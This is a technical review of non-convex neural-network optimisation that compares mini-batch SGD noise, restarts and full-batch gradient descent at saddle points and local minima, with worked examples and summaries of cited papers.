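# Mini-batch noise and restarts versus full-batch gradient descent in non-convex training

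## The training procedures and the traps they can fall into

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the loss, a measure of its errors, is low. The usual method is gradient descent, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested in 1847. It repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point, gradient descent reaches it. Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many low points and, between them, saddle points shaped like mountain passes. A procedure that only moves downhill can become very slow near a saddle point, or stop at a low point where the loss is still far above its minimum.

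Almost everyone who trains neural networks computes the gradient on a small random sample of the training data, a mini-batch, because this takes less computation, although it makes each step slightly wrong. Bottou (1991), in *Stochastic Gradient Learning in Neural Networks*, pointed out that if a training set holds several copies of the same examples, the full gradient averages many identical terms, and a sample gives a good estimate with much less computation. He also gave a second reason, which people have argued about ever since. Full-batch descent converges to a local minimum and then cannot leave it, whereas the randomness of sampling usually lets descent escape. Restarting from new weights is a cruder way to address the same problem.

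### The loss and three ways down it

Suppose there are N training examples and write ℓᵢ(w) for the error on example i when the weights are w. The loss is the average

L(w) = (1/N) · [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)].

Its gradient, ∇L(w), is the list of slopes, one for each weight. Because the loss is an average, ∇L is the mean of the N per-example gradients ∇ℓᵢ. Three procedures use ∇L.

| Procedure | Rule | Data behind each gradient |
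|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | dw/dt = −∇L(w) | the whole training set, at every instant |
| Full-batch gradient descent (GD) | wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) | the whole training set, once per step |
| Mini-batch SGD | wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηĝₜ, with ĝₜ the mean of ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ) over b random examples | b examples, drawn afresh each step |

η is the learning rate, or step size. Gradient flow is the limit of GD as η shrinks to zero, and it is the easiest of the three to analyze. By the chain rule, the loss changes along the flow at the rate −‖∇L(w)‖², so it never increases. GD replaces the smooth curve with straight segments, each as long as η times the gradient norm at its start. SGD ("stochastic gradient descent") also moves in straight segments but adds an error to each one.

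The direction of steepest descent depends on how the length of a step is measured. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a family of descent methods, one for each way of measuring length. If length is the largest change in any single weight, the steepest step moves every weight by the same amount and only the signs of the slopes matter. Another choice leads to Muon, a popular recent optimiser. Here, steepest descent uses the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which gives the rules in the table.

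### How large the noise is

The gradient noise is the difference between the mini-batch gradient and the full one, ξ = ĝ − ∇L. Its size follows from a short calculation. Write gᵢ for ∇ℓᵢ(w), and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients at w, which is the average of (gᵢ − ∇L)(gᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ over the training set. Draw b examples independently, with replacement. Each draw has mean ∇L, so the noise averages to zero. The covariance of ξ is 1/b² times a double sum over pairs of draws. Pairs of different draws contribute nothing, because the draws are independent, and each of the b draws paired with itself contributes Σ. Hence

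Cov(ξ) = (1/b²) · bΣ = Σ/b.

Suppose a model has a single weight and four training examples, whose gradients at the current point are 3, 1, −1 and 1. The full gradient is their mean, 1. The deviations from it are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so Σ = (4 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2. With b = 1 the noise has variance 2, which is larger than the square of the full gradient, and one draw in four gives a step uphill. With b = 2 the variance is 1, and with b = 4 it is 0.5. The typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, so halving the noise takes a batch four times as large.

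Most training code shuffles the data and works through it, which is sampling without replacement. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) corrects for this by replacing the factor 1/b with (N − b)/(b(N − 1)). In the example, b = 2 now gives a variance of 2/3, and b = 4 gives zero because the batch is then the whole training set. When N is much larger than b, the two formulas nearly agree.

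Over k steps with learning rate η and batch size b, the downhill movement grows like kη, while the covariance of the accumulated noise grows like kη²Σ/b. For the same distance travelled, the noise covariance therefore scales with η/b, at least when steps are small. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, note that this ratio acts as a kind of temperature in the special cases where the noise is about equally strong in every direction. Changing the batch size alone therefore changes the noise, while scaling the learning rate in proportion largely preserves it.

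But real gradient noise varies in strength, because Σ depends on w. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* that the noise vanishes wherever the training loss is exactly zero. Each ℓᵢ is non-negative, so if their average is zero, every ℓᵢ must be zero. Each is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. If a network is large enough to fit its training set perfectly, its noise therefore fades as the training loss approaches zero.

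### Hollows, passes and the ground between them

With one weight, the loss is a curve. Its first derivative is the slope, and its second derivative is the curvature, which is positive where the curve bends upward. With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. A point with zero gradient is a critical point. It is a local minimum if no nearby point has lower loss, and a strict saddle if at least one Hessian eigenvalue is negative, which means the loss decreases in some direction.

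Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, use a two-weight loss that shows most of this at once:

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y².

The loss surface is a valley whose floor runs along the y direction, with walls rising on either side in x. The floor has two minima, at y = 1 and y = −1, and a hump between them at y = 0. The top of the hump is a strict saddle, with curvature +1 across the valley and −1 along it. At each minimum the curvatures are 1 and 2, so the sharpness is 2. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which gradient flow ends there. The upper half of the plane is one basin and the lower half is the other. Only starting points on the line y = 0 lead to the saddle, and a random start lands on that line with probability zero. Gradient flow that starts very near the line escapes the saddle slowly, because the gradient along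 the valley is almost zero there.

The two minima are equally deep, at f = −¼, so the loss is the same whichever one training finds. Adding 0.1y to f raises the minimum on the positive side to about −0.15 and lowers the one on the negative side to about −0.35. The higher one is now a spurious local minimum, one whose loss exceeds the lowest attainable. The barrier of a minimum is the smallest rise in loss needed to leave its basin. It is about 0.16 for the shallow minimum and about 0.36 for the deep one. Gradient flow that starts in the shallow basin stays there. Noise that can occasionally raise the loss by 0.16 will move the weights into the deep basin, and will have more difficulty moving them back. This asymmetry is much of the reason people hope noise will help.

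When a loss has more minima, a noisy run can take detours. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, plot a two-weight loss with three minima in a row and two saddles between them. The noisy run they show starts near the middle minimum, crosses into the wrong outer basin first, and spends most of its time getting out.

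Even a very small network can have a spurious minimum. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) constructs one with a single ReLU unit, which outputs w·x when that is positive and zero otherwise, and two training examples with positive targets. If w·x starts slightly negative on the first example and slightly positive on the second, the unit's output and gradient are both zero on the first example, so every update comes from the second. Because the two inputs point partly away from each other, each update pushes w·x on the first example further below zero. Training ends with the second example fitted and the output on the first permanently stuck at zero, although there are weights that fit both.

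At that resting point, each example's gradient is zero, so Σ is zero and a mini-batch of any size leaves the weights unchanged. Restarting from new weights might help. This model has only one unit, and in a wide network some other unit would probably respond to the first example. But it shows that mini-batch noise cannot always move the weights out of a spurious minimum.

### Why the step size has a ceiling

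Take one weight and the loss ½λw², a bowl of curvature λ. The gradient is λw, so each step of GD gives

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ.

Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, so the weight converges to the minimum if |1 − ηλ| < 1, or 0 < η < 2/λ. With λ = 4, η must be below 0.5. At η = 0.1 the factor is 0.6 and the weight shrinks steadily. At η = 0.4 the factor is −0.6, so the weight overshoots the minimum at each step but still converges. At η = 0.5 it alternates between two points forever, and at η = 0.6 it diverges, going from 1 to −1.4, 1.96, −2.74 and so on.

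With many weights, the same recursion runs separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the sharpest direction becomes unstable first. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) explains that, on a quadratic bowl, GD converges from every starting point when η is below 2 divided by the sharpness. Above that threshold, it diverges from almost every starting point, except those with no component along the unstable directions. Islamov and colleagues extend the threshold to losses of any shape, where a GD step lowers the loss exactly when the average curvature along that step is below 2/η. Real networks often train for long stretches with their sharpness hovering around 2/η.

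The step size determines which minima GD can settle in, even without randomness. In the tilted valley, the shallow minimum has a sharpness of about 1.7 and the deep one about 2.3. A step size of 1 is stable in the first and unstable in the second, so full-batch GD at that setting cannot settle in the better minimum, regardless of any barrier. On another surface, the same instability could push training out of a bad minimum. Any comparison of SGD with GD therefore has to separate the effect of the step size η from the effect of sampling.

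### Restarts

A cold restart discards the weights and trains again from a new random initialisation. A partial reset re-initialises, shrinks or perturbs some of the weights and continues training. The best-known version is shrink-and-perturb, which *Plasticine* (2025) implements by replacing the weights w with αw + (1 − α)w′, where w′ is a fresh random draw and α lies between 0 and 1. A warm restart raises the learning rate back to a high value and keeps the weights. This differs from a "warm start", which in the literature on resets means beginning a new round of training from weights that an earlier round produced.

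### Three outcomes, four positions

A training procedure can change how fast the training loss falls, which solution the weights reach, and how well that solution performs on new data. Even where there are no traps, solutions with the same training loss can perform differently on new data. Suppose a model has two weights and a single training example, and its loss is zero wherever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. GD from the origin moves along the direction (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2), the solution of smallest norm. GD from (5, 0) does not move, because the loss there is already zero. On a new input of (1, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 5. SGD from the origin also finds the smallest-norm solution. A preference like this, which comes from the procedure rather than the loss, is called implicit regularisation. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions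 And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the field has judged optimisers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution they reach.

In trained networks, lower training loss can come with worse performance on new data. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with a version of L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from past gradients. L-BFGS, when allowed to overfit, reached much lower training loss, but SGD's solutions did better on new data and lay in flatter, better-connected regions. The two methods differ in more than their noise, so the comparison does not show that noise caused the result.

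Bottou's view is that gradient noise lets training escape saddles and poor minima where full-batch GD would get stuck. A second view is that many minima fit the training data, and noise steers the weights to ones that also do well on new data. Others dispute both views, holding that full-batch training can do as well with the right step size, training time and regularisation. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) made this case early on for large batches. Finally, some attribute the benefit to restarts, because a fresh initialisation or a sudden jump in the learning rate can move training to another basin when the small errors of a mini-batch cannot.

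## The case that noise carries training past saddle points

How long a saddle point delays gradient descent depends on where the weights start. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, illustrate this with the loss f = x₁² − x₂² and a step size of η = 1/4. The gradient is (2x₁, −2x₂), so each step of GD halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 3/2. Suppose the weights have left the saddle once |x₂| reaches 1. The number of steps this takes is

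ln(1/|x₂|) / ln(3/2), rounded up.

Gradient descent takes 12 steps to escape the saddle from x₂ = 10⁻² and 57 from x₂ = 10⁻¹⁰. From x₂ = 0 it never escapes, because each step multiplies x₂ by 3/2, which leaves it at zero.

Moving the start ten times closer to the line x₂ = 0 adds fewer than six steps. A single saddle like this one therefore causes a long delay only if the weights start extremely close to the line or something pushes them there. A little noise in the x₂ direction prevents the delay, because the gradient then amplifies whatever displacement the noise produces. Escaping a local minimum is harder, because the noise must push the weights uphill over a barrier.

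### Gradient descent escapes eventually

Lee and colleagues proved that GD has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle if the starting point is drawn from a continuous distribution and the step size is below 1/M, where M is the largest absolute curvature anywhere on the loss surface. So if every saddle is strict and GD converges, it ends with probability one at a second-order stationary point, which has zero gradient and no direction of negative curvature.

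The proof starts with the points from which GD stays near the saddle. They lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, like the line x₂ = 0 in the plane, so they have zero volume. When η is below 1/M, the GD step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Running it backwards from the surface gives the points that land there after one step, two steps, and so on. Each of these sets also has zero volume, as does their union, so a random start misses it with probability 1.

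The original result covered a countable number of saddles, but neural networks usually have connected sets of critical points, because rescaling the weights of adjacent layers often leaves the output unchanged. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to critical points that are not isolated, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends it to related methods such as block coordinate descent, which updates a few weights at a time.

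None of these theorems bounds how long convergence takes. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) explicitly warns that almost-sure convergence need not be fast.

### A chain of saddles

Du and colleagues asked whether GD from an ordinary random start can take impractically long. They first describe two cases they consider unnatural. In one, GD starts in an extremely thin band around the line x₂ = 0. In the other, it starts far away on a long slope leading to the saddle. With η = 1/4, each step along that slope moves x₁ forward by 1 and halves x₂. After R steps x₂ has shrunk by a factor of 2ᴿ, and GD needs about 1.7R more steps at the saddle to undo the shrinkage, so the delay is very long only if R is very large.

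In their main construction, the saddles themselves cause the same shrinkage. GD passes several saddles in a row, each with a different escape direction. At the first saddle, x₁ grows while all the other coordinates shrink. Once x₁ has grown enough, the weights move to a second saddle, where x₂ is the escape direction. Because x₂ has been shrinking until then, the second escape starts much closer to the line on which GD gets stuck.

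With the factors from the first example, each escape takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Suppose every coordinate starts at 10⁻², the escaping coordinate grows by a factor of 3/2 per step, and the coordinates that have not yet started to escape halve. The first escape takes 12 steps, which reduces x₂ to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the second takes 32 steps. By then x₃ has halved 44 times, and the third escape takes 87 steps. The fourth takes 236.

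Suppose the loss near each saddle falls as γx² along the escape direction and rises as κx² along the others, with κ larger than γ. Du and colleagues show that the total time GD takes to get past each saddle after the first is at least (κ + γ)/γ times the total time it took to get past the previous one. Their proof uses κ = e ≈ 2.72 and γ = 1, so the factor is about 3.7. With ten saddles, GD has still not left the last one after 136,000 steps.

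Turning this into a legitimate loss takes four more steps:

1. Polynomial pieces join the quadratic regions, so that the loss is smooth and has no extra critical points between them.
2. The path then runs through d dimensions. It passes d saddles and ends at a minimum.
3. Reflecting the path in every coordinate puts the saddles in the interior of the region and creates 2ᵈ symmetric minima.
4. A classical extension theorem defines the loss on the rest of the space. The extension may add critical points, but GD never goes near them.

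When the starting point is drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, GD with a step size of at most 1/M stays a constant distance from every minimum for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. GD with occasional random perturbations gets close to a minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d. Both results also hold for Gaussian starting points. In simulations with d = 5 and d = 10, each plateau in the loss under GD was longer than the previous one by a roughly constant factor, while perturbed GD spent about the same number of steps at every saddle.

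Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, shows the same effect in two dimensions. The saddles form a staircase, so the weights must escape to the right, then upward, then to the right again. While one coordinate escapes, the other shrinks towards the centre line of its block. In simulations with nine saddles, GD eventually stopped because the distance to the centre line became too small for the computer's number format to represent, and the coordinate was rounded exactly onto the line. Lee and colleagues' theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so its guarantee no longer applied. Adding Gaussian noise to both coordinates at every step let the weights reach the minimum quickly. Zuo's loss is less smooth than the one Du and colleagues built, because it does not have second derivatives everywhere.

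These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Du and colleagues placed the minima outside the region where training starts, and left open whether GD can be as slow when a minimum lies inside it. They also note that GD from a reasonable random start stays away from every saddle when finding the square root of a matrix. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases. GD from 100 random starts reliably found a minimum as good as the one found by a method that uses curvature and needs more computation. The chain proves that GD has no general guarantee of speed, but it provides little evidence of how often training a network resembles the chain.

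### Adding noise on purpose

*Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) gave the first polynomial bound for noisy descent on strict-saddle losses. It showed that adding random noise to the gradient at every step brings descent close to a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the number of weights. The paper applied this result to tensor decomposition, which means writing a multi-way table of numbers as a sum of simple parts. It introduced an objective that makes every saddle of that problem strict, which gave the first streaming method for the problem with a global convergence guarantee. The bound was too large to be practical because it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of weights.

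Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, removed almost all of the dependence on dimension. Their perturbed gradient descent works as follows:

1. Run ordinary GD with a step size proportional to 1/M.
2. If the gradient is very small and there has been no recent perturbation, move the weights to a random point in a small ball around their current position.
3. Continue with GD for a fixed number of steps.
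4. If the loss has hardly fallen by then, stop and return the point from before the perturbation. Otherwise carry on.

The guarantee concerns an approximate second-order stationary point. Its gradient norm is at most ε and its most negative curvature is no lower than −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes from place to place. With high probability, perturbed GD finds such a point in about

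M(f(x₀) − f*) / ε²

steps, multiplied by a power of a logarithm. Here f(x₀) is the starting loss and f* is the lowest possible loss. Ordinary GD has the same bound, without the logarithms, for the easier goal of finding any point with a small gradient, which could be a saddle.

The algorithm's parameters explain the match. Ignoring logarithms, each successful perturbation lowers the loss by about √(ε³/ρ) within about M/√(ρε) steps, an average of ε²/M per step. An ordinary GD step with a gradient of size ε lowers the loss by about the same amount. The total loss available therefore limits the number of steps spent escaping saddles as well as the number spent moving down slopes.

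Perturbation works because the starting points from which GD gets stuck form a thin band around the saddle. In the example f = x₁² − x₂², the points that need more than 23 steps to escape lie within about 10⁻⁴ of the line x₂ = 0. A random push drawn from a disc of radius 0.01 lands in that band only about 1% of the time. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random push's length lies along any one direction. But the escape time depends on the logarithm of the displacement, so at the example's growth rate a million dimensions add only about 17 steps.

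Later results relax the assumptions. For training with mini-batch gradients, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) shows that SGD with added perturbations reaches an approximate second-order stationary point in about ε⁻⁴ steps, provided that each stochastic gradient varies smoothly with the weights. Without that condition, the bound gains a factor of d. SGD's standard rate for reaching a point with a small gradient is also ε⁻⁴. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) replaces the constant M, which neural networks generally lack, with a curvature bound that depends on the initial loss. *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (Qin, Cantoni and Pu, 2025) studies a network of machines that each hold part of the objective and exchange weights with their neighbours. Adding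 noise at every machine and every step again replaces exponential dependence on dimension with polynomial dependence, but it also makes the machines disagree more.

### Mini-batch noise may point the wrong way

All of these guarantees rely on deliberately added noise that is equally strong in every direction. Mini-batch noise comes from differences between training examples and may have no component along the escape direction.

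A training set of two examples can show this. If their losses are (x₁ − 1)² − x₂² − 1 and (x₁ + 1)² − x₂² − 1, their average is x₁² − x₂², the loss from the start of this section. With batches of one, the gradient noise is +2 or −2 along x₁ and always zero along x₂, so SGD that starts at the saddle moves back and forth along x₁ and never escapes. If the losses are instead x₁² − x₂² + 0.01x₂ and x₁² − x₂² − 0.01x₂, the average is the same, but the noise is ±0.01 along x₂ and zero along x₁. The first step displaces x₂ by 0.0025, later steps amplify the displacement, and SGD typically leaves the saddle after about 15 steps. This noise is 200 times smaller than in the first case, but it lets SGD escape because it is along x₂, the direction in which the loss curves downward.

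Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, gives the general rule. Let z be the displacement from the saddle along a Hessian eigenvector with curvature λ, and let σ² be the variance of the gradient noise along that eigenvector. On a quadratic surface, one step of SGD changes the expected square of z as follows:

E[z²] after the step = (1 − ηλ)² z² + η²σ².

When λ is negative the first term grows, and the second supplies the displacement if z starts at zero. To leading order, the time to reach a distance r from the saddle is

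T ≈ (1 / η|λ|) · ln(r/δ),

where δ is the larger of the initial displacement and σ√(η/(2|λ|)). Balsubramani measured escape times on a three-weight loss with one escape direction, and they followed this formula.

The formula also shows that escape time depends only weakly on the amount of noise. A batch four times as large halves σ, which adds (ln 2)/(η|λ|) steps, or about two in the example. The usual comparison between small and large batches should therefore show only a small difference at a strict saddle, as long as some noise points along the escape direction. Escape time becomes infinite only when σ and the initial displacement are both exactly zero.

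Lee and colleagues also note that the early proofs needed noise with large variance in every direction, and that sampling training examples often fails to provide it. Du and colleagues expect SGD in general to take exponential time in the worst case, and they cite the 2015 result for the polynomial bound that holds when the noise covariance has a positive lower bound in every direction.

In a neural network, mini-batch noise can have no component along the escape direction from a saddle. Suppose two hidden units have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights. Every training example then gives them identical gradients, so a mini-batch of any size moves them together, and its noise cannot help if escaping the saddle requires the units to become different. Random initialisation normally prevents exact copies, but nearly identical units receive nearly identical noise, so the noise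 that could separate them is weak.

### Flat saddles and deep linear networks

The guarantees also require strict saddles. The loss x₁² − x₂⁴ has a non-strict saddle at the origin, where it falls along x₂ but has zero curvature in that direction. With η = 1/4, each GD step adds x₂³ to x₂, so escaping from x₂ = 10⁻² takes about 5,000 steps, compared with 12 on the quadratic. Noise still moves x₂, but at first only as a random walk, because GD does not steadily amplify x₂ near the origin. Lee and colleagues explain that no theorem of this kind can drop the strictness condition entirely, because even checking whether such a degenerate point is a local minimum is computationally intractable in the worst case.

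Saddles with no negative curvature occur in models that people study, including tree tensor networks and deep linear networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear step between them. It can only represent a linear function, but its loss is non-convex in the weights. The simplest version has one weight per layer and is trained to make their product equal a target s. With two layers the loss is ½(s − ab)², and its curvatures at a = b = 0 are s and −s, so the origin is a strict saddle. With three layers the loss is ½(s − abc)², and all its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the saddle is flat.

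When such networks start from small weights, the loss falls in stages, staying nearly constant while the weights are close to one saddle, then dropping quickly and levelling off near the next. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Noise seems likely to help here, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of mini-batch noise.

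In their setup a fixed "teacher" matrix generates the correct outputs, and the network has to learn it. The teacher acts along a few separate pairs of input and output directions, called modes. Each mode has a strength s, a singular value of the matrix. Let w be the strength with which the network currently reproduces a mode, so that w starts near zero and should reach s. Under gradient flow in a network with k layers,

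dw/dt = k(s − w) w^(2 − 2/k).

This holds if the layers stay balanced (each carries an equal share of the mode) and the modes do not mix. For two layers, the equation becomes dw/dt = 2(s − w)w. A small w grows exponentially at rate 2s, so stronger modes emerge first. Starting from w = 0.001, modes of strength 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 are half learned after times of about 3.5, 4.7 and 7.5. Adding layers makes the start much slower, because it flattens the saddle at zero. From w = 10⁻⁶, a mode of strength 1 is half learned after a time of about 7 with two layers and about 500 with four.

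Corlouer and colleagues then added the noise of mini-batch sampling, modelled as a continuous random process. They assumed Gaussian inputs and fresh data at every step. The noise gives w a small extra drift and a random movement whose variance per unit of time is

(η/b) k² [2(s − w)² + σ²] w^(4 − 4/k),

where b is the batch size and σ² is now the variance of any random error in the training labels. The final factor is zero when w is zero. Mini-batch noise therefore disappears at exactly the point where the mode needs a push. For two layers, with s = 1, no label noise and the study's default setting of η = 0.005 and b = 1, the random movement of a small w over one unit of time is about 20% of w. Over the same time the gradient multiplies w by about 7.4. The noise makes a growing mode fluctuate, but it does not start one.

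The experiments used 12 × 12 weight matrices, mostly in networks with two or four layers, and a teacher with strengths 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient flow, strongest first, and took longer over each than full-batch GD did. The continuous equation does not explain the size of the delay: in one comparison SGD needed about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the equation needed about 30. The assumptions about balance and mixing also held only approximately, since modes mixed briefly during learning. The order of learning and the general pattern of the noise still held.

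Without label noise, the random movement stops when w reaches s, and SGD settles at the same value as gradient flow. With label noise, the mode keeps fluctuating around a value close to s, with variance of about (η/b)(k/2)σ²s^(2 − 2/k). For two layers, s = 1, a label variance of 0.1 and the default settings, the typical error is about 0.02. Even with exact labels, noise of equal strength in every direction, which the escape theorems use, left the strongest mode more spread out at the end of training than the simulated mini-batch noise did. This extra spread comes from injecting noise at every step, and perturbed GD avoids most of it by adding noise only when the gradient is small.

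The equations also show why full-batch training of a deep linear network avoids the exponential delay in Du and colleagues' construction. In their chain of saddles, the coordinates needed for later escapes shrink while the weights are near earlier saddles. In a deep linear network, every unlearned mode keeps growing during the earlier plateaus, because w and (s − w) are both positive. The later escapes have already begun by the time the weights reach those saddles, so there is no shrinkage for noise to undo.

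## The case that noise carries training out of bad local minima

At a local minimum, unlike at a saddle, every gradient step pulls the weights back towards the bottom, so only noise can move them out of the basin. It can do this in a single step or by pushing them up the side over many steps, depending on how far one noisy step reaches compared with the width of the basin. Different theories describe the two cases.

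### Descent on a smoothed loss

Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, deal with long noisy steps. They split each SGD update in two. A full-batch step takes the weights to vₜ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ), and the noise then moves them to wₜ₊₁ = vₜ − ηξₜ. SGD never computes the points vₜ, but they follow a simple rule. Taking a full-batch step from wₜ₊₁ gives

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − ηξₜ − η∇L(vₜ − ηξₜ).

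The noise averages to zero, so if its distribution stays fixed at the one for the current weights,

E[vₜ₊₁] = vₜ − η∇g(vₜ), where g(v) = E[L(v − ηξ)].

This is a gradient descent step on g, the loss averaged over the positions to which the noise might move the weights. Averaging smooths out features of the loss that are narrower than the typical distance the noise moves the weights.

Take one weight and the loss L(w) = ½w² − 0.05 cos(20w), a bowl with ripples about 0.31 apart. It has seven local minima, and the lowest is at w = 0. Gradient flow from w = 2 stops at the outermost one, near w = 0.89, where the loss is 0.37 instead of −0.05. If ηξ is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the smoothed loss is

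g(w) = ½w² − 0.05 e^(−200s²) cos(20w) + a constant.

With s = 0.05, the ripples shrink by about 40% and five of the seven minima remain. With s = 0.15, the ripples shrink by 99% and only the minimum at zero is left.

The smoothed loss need not be convex. Kleinberg and colleagues require only that it be one-point convex with respect to some target w*, meaning that

−∇g(v) · (w* − v) ≥ c‖w* − v‖²

for a constant c > 0. In words, the downhill direction of g always leans towards w*, and leans harder the further away v is. Such a function can have no other local minimum. The target need not be the lowest point of the original loss, because smoothing also removes a deep pit if it is narrow enough.

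Under this condition the expected squared distance to w* shrinks by a constant factor at every step, while the noise adds a constant amount, so the distance levels off above zero. If the length of the noise never exceeds r, then by the theorem, with probability at least one half, the weights come within a squared distance of order ηr²/c of w* and stay within that distance, up to a logarithmic factor, for a long time.

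Noise large enough to smooth out the ripples also keeps the weights moving. In the example, with s = 0.15 and η = 0.02, the weight typically wanders about 0.75 either side of zero. The theorem requires a smaller η, below about 0.002. At that step size, the same smoothing would require much stronger gradient noise, and the weight would wander over a distance of about 2.3. Kleinberg and colleagues address this by lowering the learning rate in stages. On a spiky test function they designed, weak noise left SGD in bad minima and very strong noise produced a random walk. Intermediate noise brought most runs within 1.5 of the target, and continuing with progressively weaker noise brought them close to it.

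They then looked for one-point convexity in real networks. They trained ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers, each with about a million weights, on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the data), they checked whether the negative gradient pointed partly towards the weights that the run finally reached. It did in every run, except during the early epochs of DenseNet on CIFAR-10. The same was true at 100 random points around each position, within slightly more than one SGD step. VGG, another image classifier, did not show the pattern.

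Defining the target as the end of the run is somewhat circular, so Kleinberg and colleagues also ran 50 continuations from a shared early stage of a smaller ResNet. The continuations ended far apart, but only 2 of 343,000 checks between any point on any path and any endpoint failed. These results show that the loss slopes toward the endpoints along SGD's paths, but not that noise is the reason. The loss could slope that way simply because there were no bad minima nearby, and Kleinberg and colleagues trained no network with full-batch descent for comparison.

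### Climbing over a barrier

If a noisy step is much shorter than the basin is wide, many draws of noise have to push the same way. The price of this follows from a short calculation. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, and the weights climb out along a path that moves them by ηu at each step. The noise has to supply −(u + ∇L), and the probability of such a draw falls as exp(−‖u + ∇L‖²/2σ²). The square can be rewritten:

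‖u + ∇L‖² = ‖u − ∇L‖² + 4u · ∇L.

Each step raises the loss by about ηu · ∇L. Adding up the exponents over a climb of height ΔL gives at least 2ΔL/(ησ²), with equality when u = ∇L. The likeliest escape is therefore gradient flow run backwards, and the expected wait for one is roughly

T ≈ exp(2ΔL / ησ²).

With ΔL = σ² = 1 and η = 0.4, the exponential factor is e⁵, or about 150. Quadrupling the batch size divides σ² by four and raises the factor to e²⁰, about 5 × 10⁸. At a strict saddle, the same change added only about two steps. Quadrupling both the batch size and η would leave the factor at e⁵, provided that training remains stable at the larger step size.

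It also follows that the weights stay longer in deep minima than in shallow ones. In the tilted valley described earlier, the barrier is about 0.16 for the shallow minimum and 0.36 for the deep one. If ησ² is 0.08, the corresponding factors are about 50 and 7,600, so the weights stay in the deep minimum roughly 150 times as long.

The width of the barrier does not appear in the formula because the formula assumes small steps. The rippled bowl shows how this result relates to the smoothing account above. The highest ripple between an outer minimum and the centre is about 0.066. With the earlier values of η = 0.02 and σ = 7.5, the exponent is about 0.1 and the ripple is no obstacle. Cutting η to 0.0005 while keeping σ the same raises the exponential factor to about 110, and the weight gets stuck for long periods.

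### The costliest trap on any route

Azizian and colleagues prove that, for a loss with several minima, the expected number of steps to the global minimum scales as exp(E/η), and they show how to compute E. They draw a graph whose nodes are the critical points of the loss, with an edge wherever gradient flow runs from one to another. Each edge has a weight of zero in the downhill direction and twice the rise in loss divided by σ² in the uphill direction.

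Adding up the climbs on the easiest route from the start to the global minimum can greatly underestimate the training time, because the weights may fall into another minimum first. Suppose training starts in a minimum with loss 0, and ησ² = 0.4. On one side, a saddle of height 1 leads to the global minimum. On the other, a saddle of height 1.2 leads to a minimum with loss −1. The direct route takes about e⁵ ≈ 150 steps. But the weights cross the higher saddle e⁻¹ times as often as the lower one, so on average a run falls into the other minimum 0.37 times, and each fall takes about e¹¹ ≈ 60,000 steps to undo. These falls therefore add an average of about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 steps.

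The exponent 10 is 2 × (1 − (−1))/0.4, where 1 − (−1) is the climb from the floor of the decoy to the last saddle before the global minimum. The height of the saddle at the entrance to the decoy cancels out, because a higher saddle makes falls into the decoy rarer and makes each one last longer by the same factor. Azizian and colleagues likewise find E = 2ΔL/σ² in their example, with ΔL measured from the decoy's floor. Few runs take close to the mean number of steps, because about three-quarters of the runs in this illustration never visit the decoy and finish after a few hundred steps, while the rest take much longer.

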